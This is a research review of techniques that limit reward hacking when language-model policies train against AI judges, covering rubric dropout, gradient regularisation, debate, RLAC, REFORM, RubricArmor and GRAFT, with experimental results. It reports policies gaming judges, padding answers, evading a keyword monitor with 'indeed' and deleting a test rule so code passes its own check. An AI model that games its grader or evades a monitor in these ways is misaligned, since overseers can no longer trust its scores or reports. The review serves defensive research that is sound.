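A team that finds its policy exploiting the judge can stop the run early or switch to a stronger judge. To continue training with a judge of similar strength, it has to retrain the judge, rewrite the criteria, or leave both fixed and change how the policy learns from the score.

### Keeping the judge frozen

Freezing a judge keeps scores comparable throughout a run and lets a team audit the judge only once. Retraining the judge in the middle of the run loses both benefits. The team can keep them if it slows exploitation in some other way.

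In *Rubric Dropout*, the code drops a random share of a question's criteria at each training step, keeps at least three, and computes the score from the rest. All answers to a question are scored on the same subset in that step, so they remain comparable. On average, this doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially for answers that score higher than the others because of one criterion.

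Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1.0 in weighted score, one through a single criterion of weight 1.0 and the other through five criteria of weight 0.2. If the code drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 0.5. The first lead is always 0 or 1, while the second is usually 0.4 or 0.6, so their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.22. Noise slows learning, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. The paper offers this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

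The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored answers to benchmark questions held out of training. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy reached its highest reference score, 31.2%, around step 240. The reference score then declined while the training judge's score rose to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent, with the gap in points.

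| Policy and share of criteria dropped | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: gap | Science: reference score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 8B, about 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4B, none | 23.2 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 4B, about 50% | 26.2 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, none | 16.3 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| 1.7B, about 50% | 16.3 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

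Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest policy's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were close (67.5% and 69.8%), so a team that could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

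Almost every figure comes from a single run. The only repeated setting was the medical run with the 4-billion-parameter policy and 50% dropout, which averaged 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, no better than the run without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more credible because it is larger than that three-point difference.

Many lists also contain near-duplicates. For one question about a childhood elbow injury, four of the 16 criteria concern the name of the condition and the usual age range. Dropping eight criteria at random removes all four only about 4% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so all four disappear about half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and two domains. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two ordinary-dropout runs, and the stronger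 run beat both block-dropout runs.

Neither version corrects the judge. If a longer answer gives a lenient judge more text to match to every criterion, longer answers have an advantage whichever subset of the criteria is used.

### Penalising steep gains

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the score alone and change the training algorithm. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how a small change in each of the policy's weights would change the average score. Their method subtracts a penalty for steep slopes:

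objective = average score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows where the slopes get steeper, and the update moves the weights away from there. In one set-up, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent writing the answers.

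The method relies on steep slopes being a sign of scoring errors. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a large jump in score between two nearly identical answers must be partly a mistake. For example, a judge might give a wrong solution 1 out of 5, but 5 out of 5 once it contains some stray brackets. Ackermann and colleagues derive a minimum for the resulting error:

excess error ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

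P is the share of answer pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K. L is an upper limit on how fast true quality can change with distance, and K is larger than Lδ. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The excess error is how much worse the scorer predicts preferences between answers than the true reward would. Lowering P lowers the minimum excess error.

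The bound shows that sharp jumps imply errors, but a judge can also err without them. If it gives an invented refusal the same high score however the policy words it, the penalty would do little to discourage the refusal. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong solutions, though they did not observe this. They also note that true quality may not change gradually in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong.

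One test of gradient regularisation used GSM8K school mathematics problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was given the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy kept rising after the policy's true accuracy had peaked, and the policy filled its answers with brackets and new HTML tags. The table compares gradient regularisation with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

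| Policy and source of the training score | Accuracy before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation raised the smaller policy's accuracy by 20 points when the judge gave the score, but by only 4 when a rule did. Most of its benefit under the judge therefore seems to come from preventing exploitation. The KL penalty worked for the larger policy but barely helped the smaller one, and in experiments by researchers at Meta and Yale, a similar penalty did not prevent severe hacking at any strength. Even with gradient regularisation, training with the judge still produced less accurate policies than training with the rule. The judge could also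 see the correct answer, which made its task easier than checking medical criteria.

### Giving a frozen judge an opponent's critique

A team can also improve what the judge reads. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The solver's score is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's score is the remaining share.

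Without the critic, the policy soon exploited the judge, so the score rose while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Slower training could account for some of the delay in hacking, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

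The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake correctly.

### Retraining the scorer

All these methods leave the judge's errors in place. In the earlier worked example, a judge's accuracy fell from 93% to 18% because the policy's answers had changed while the judge stayed frozen. A scorer that keeps learning could adapt as those answers change.

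*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this. It trains a critic alongside the policy. For each answer, the critic names one likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program would fail. An external validator then checks it. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

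For biographies, the validator checks claims against Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks.

Wu and colleagues compared a trained critic with a frozen one on programming tasks. The share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final difference in the policy's performance was small. After training with the frozen critic, the policy solved one more of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark than it had before, compared with three more after training with the trained critic.

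The biography results are less clear. All four versions below use Qwen3-4B and eight-sentence biographies:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts in place of the validator's | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

With the frozen critic, the policy lost about two correct facts per biography and more than eight incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues call the resulting high share of correct facts superficial because the policy wrote fewer facts, but many readers would consider the change an improvement. The trained critic is better for someone who also wants more information.

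In the last row, the validator's verdicts are random. Without a reliable outside signal, the critic can't learn to find real faults, and the policy gains nothing from avoiding them. This experiment froze the critic, which chooses what to check. The validator, which decides whether the fault is real, used the same method with both critics. The comparison therefore shows that a fixed way of looking for faults becomes less effective, but it doesn't test whether a fixed way of judging them does too.

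### Training the judge before the policy

Two other methods retrain a scorer but finish before policy training starts. One is Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It alternates between training a rubric generator and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B. The generator writes criteria from the question alone, and the judge uses them to choose between two answers. Both receive a reward when the choice matches an existing preference label, and the judge receives more for addressing every criterion.

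The judge trains first, on criteria that stay fixed during that phase, so its reward doesn't vary with the generator's experiments. Training the generator first lowered the average score on tests of judging from 74.8 to 72.4.

The preference labels come from a fixed dataset, which the policy cannot alter. If the judge and the generator earned reward only for agreeing with each other, they could settle on any convention, such as always preferring the longer answer. The labels penalise conventions that contradict them, but they would still reinforce a preference for length if longer answers usually won in the data.

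Rubric-ARM, once trained, produced better policies than RM-R1, another trained judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 on instruction-following and preference benchmarks before training, 52.3 after training with RM-R1 and 55.4 after training with Rubric-ARM. The result supports training a judge carefully before freezing it. It doesn't test updating the judge during the policy's run, because both parts of Rubric-ARM are frozen while the policy trains.

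*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that looks for mistakes in a reward model without written criteria before a policy finds them. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a language model trained to give preferred answers and builds a reply word by word, choosing among the most likely continuations and favouring those that the reward model scores low. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM trains a second language model on the same preference data with the labels swapped, and steers it toward high scores.

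They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests these pairs influence it most. If a new version of the good answer scores below the original bad one, or a new bad answer scores above the original good one, they add the pair to the data in the right order. They then retrain the reward model from scratch. On average, the new model's accuracy fell less when test answers contained padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Policies trained with it kept their quality.

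Human preference labels determine which language model should produce good answers and which should produce bad ones. Without these labels, there would be no way to identify which of the reward model's scores to correct. But no person labels the new answers, and a search for low scores may find answers that are actually bad. If the steering makes a good answer bad, REFORM will train the reward model to prefer a bad answer. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the answers kept their intended quality, and they suggest collecting human labels for the new answers.

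### Changing the criteria

Rewriting the criteria can close gaps that no retraining of the judge would fix, and people can read the new criteria before using them. RubricArmor, an attack-and-repair method from Yang and colleagues, rewrites the criteria before training, so the policy has no influence on them. It accepts a repair only if the attacking answer then scores lower and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

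With the repaired criteria, the judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, up from 70.1% with the original ones. The figure was only 71.7% when a model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them. In one test, the average list grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

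Yang and colleagues then used the criteria to train three policies on 2,000 questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating criteria. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired criteria, compared with 18.2% with unrepaired ones. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with repaired criteria and 41.7% with unrepaired ones.

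The gains under a length correction suggest that the policies did more than write longer answers, but they are only indirect evidence of less hacking, because the experiments compare finished policies and don't track the training score against a reference judge's score during training. In the main experiments, the same Gemini model also attacked the criteria, confirmed the defects, repaired them and reviewed the repairs, so a defect it fails to recognise can remain after every round.

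Criteria can also change during training in response to the policy's current answers, which lets them cover faults that nobody predicted. Xu and colleagues' comparison includes published results for one such method, OnlineRubrics. Training with it raised the policy's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 55.0%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. The same model trained with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's verdicts reached an ordinary rate of 56.2% and a length-corrected rate of 44.8%. Much of OnlineRubrics' gain may therefore reflect longer answers, although the OnlineRubrics and Rubric-ARM results come from separate experiments.

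A simpler change is to add criteria that penalise known faults. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method called RIFL that appends the same negative criteria to every list. This helps with those faults, but a policy can develop others. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, another soon replaced it.

### Learning an exploit and then removing it

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty can push a policy toward undetected exploits. In one of the paper's toy tasks, the correct answer to a question about colour earns 1.0, and a needless "actually" or "indeed" earns another 0.1. A monitor detects "actually" but misses "indeed". If training penalises detected cases, "A banana is indeed yellow" becomes the best-scoring answer, and the policy learns to write it.

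Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the score unchanged and controls which parameters each answer updates. It freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters, called retain and forget. The policy writes its answers with both sets active. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget set, while unflagged answers update both. The policy also trains separately on tasks that don't allow the exploit, with only the retain set active. After training, the developers delete the forget set. A flagged answer keeps its full score, so the policy gains nothing by switching from "actually" to "indeed".

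The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. The model returns a solution and a test program, and earns full marks if the solution passes its own test. The monitor detected test programs that accept anything, but missed those where the model had deleted the rule requiring it to use each number once. With a penalty, the model stopped writing programs that accept anything, but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never after the developers removed the forget set. Its accuracy on a version of the game that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points above its starting level.

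Cheating that the monitor missed never spread in this test, probably because the kind it detected already earned the maximum reward. If the monitor had missed the easiest exploit, training on unflagged answers would have reinforced that exploit in both sets of parameters. Deleting the forget set can also remove useful skills, and in two of six toy tasks, performance fell to nearly zero without the separate practice. Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments did not use a language model as the monitor. The near misses that judges credit in medical answers may be much harder to flag than a test program that accepts anything.

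### Where the cases for freezing and retraining part

People who favor freezing the judge assume that a scorer that changes with the policy will come to reward whatever the policy does, while those who favor retraining assume that a fixed scorer won't keep up as the policy changes. Which danger is greater depends on whether changes to the scorer must be checked against evidence that the policy can't influence.

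The critic in debate earned reward for persuading a frozen judge, and without a word limit it learned to exploit that judge. RLAC's critic earned reward only for faults that an external check confirmed, and the benefit disappeared when the verdicts were random. EvoLM and Rubric-ARM also differ in whether their labels come from outside the system. EvoLM takes its labels from the order of the policy's own answers, while Rubric-ARM takes them from existing preference data. EvoRubric's frozen verifier is only a partial safeguard because the generator can learn to exploit its errors.

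The evidence must be something the policy can't shape, and it must apply to the answers the policy currently writes. Rubric-ARM's preference labels meet the first condition, but they contain no examples of tricks the policy discovers later. A check against Wikipedia meets both conditions for biographies, but few open-ended tasks have such a source. For a research plan or medical advice, the closest substitute is to have experts label current answers during the run. The policy would still influence which answers they see, and it might also learn to mislead them, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found.

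None of these papers compares retraining the judge on fresh expert labels with keeping it frozen. A fair test would start two runs with the same policy, judge and criteria, and retrain the judge in only one. A reference judge and human readers would compare the two runs' answers throughout. In a third run, the money for labels could go toward a stronger frozen judge instead.

The methods for limiting exploitation also need a common test. *Rubric Dropout* measures its effect on answers scored against written criteria, while Ackermann and colleagues test their penalty with a language model judge only in mathematics, where the judge sees the correct answer. Neither study compares its method with the other's or combines it with criteria repaired before training. GRAFT has not yet been tested against a policy that exploits a language model judge.
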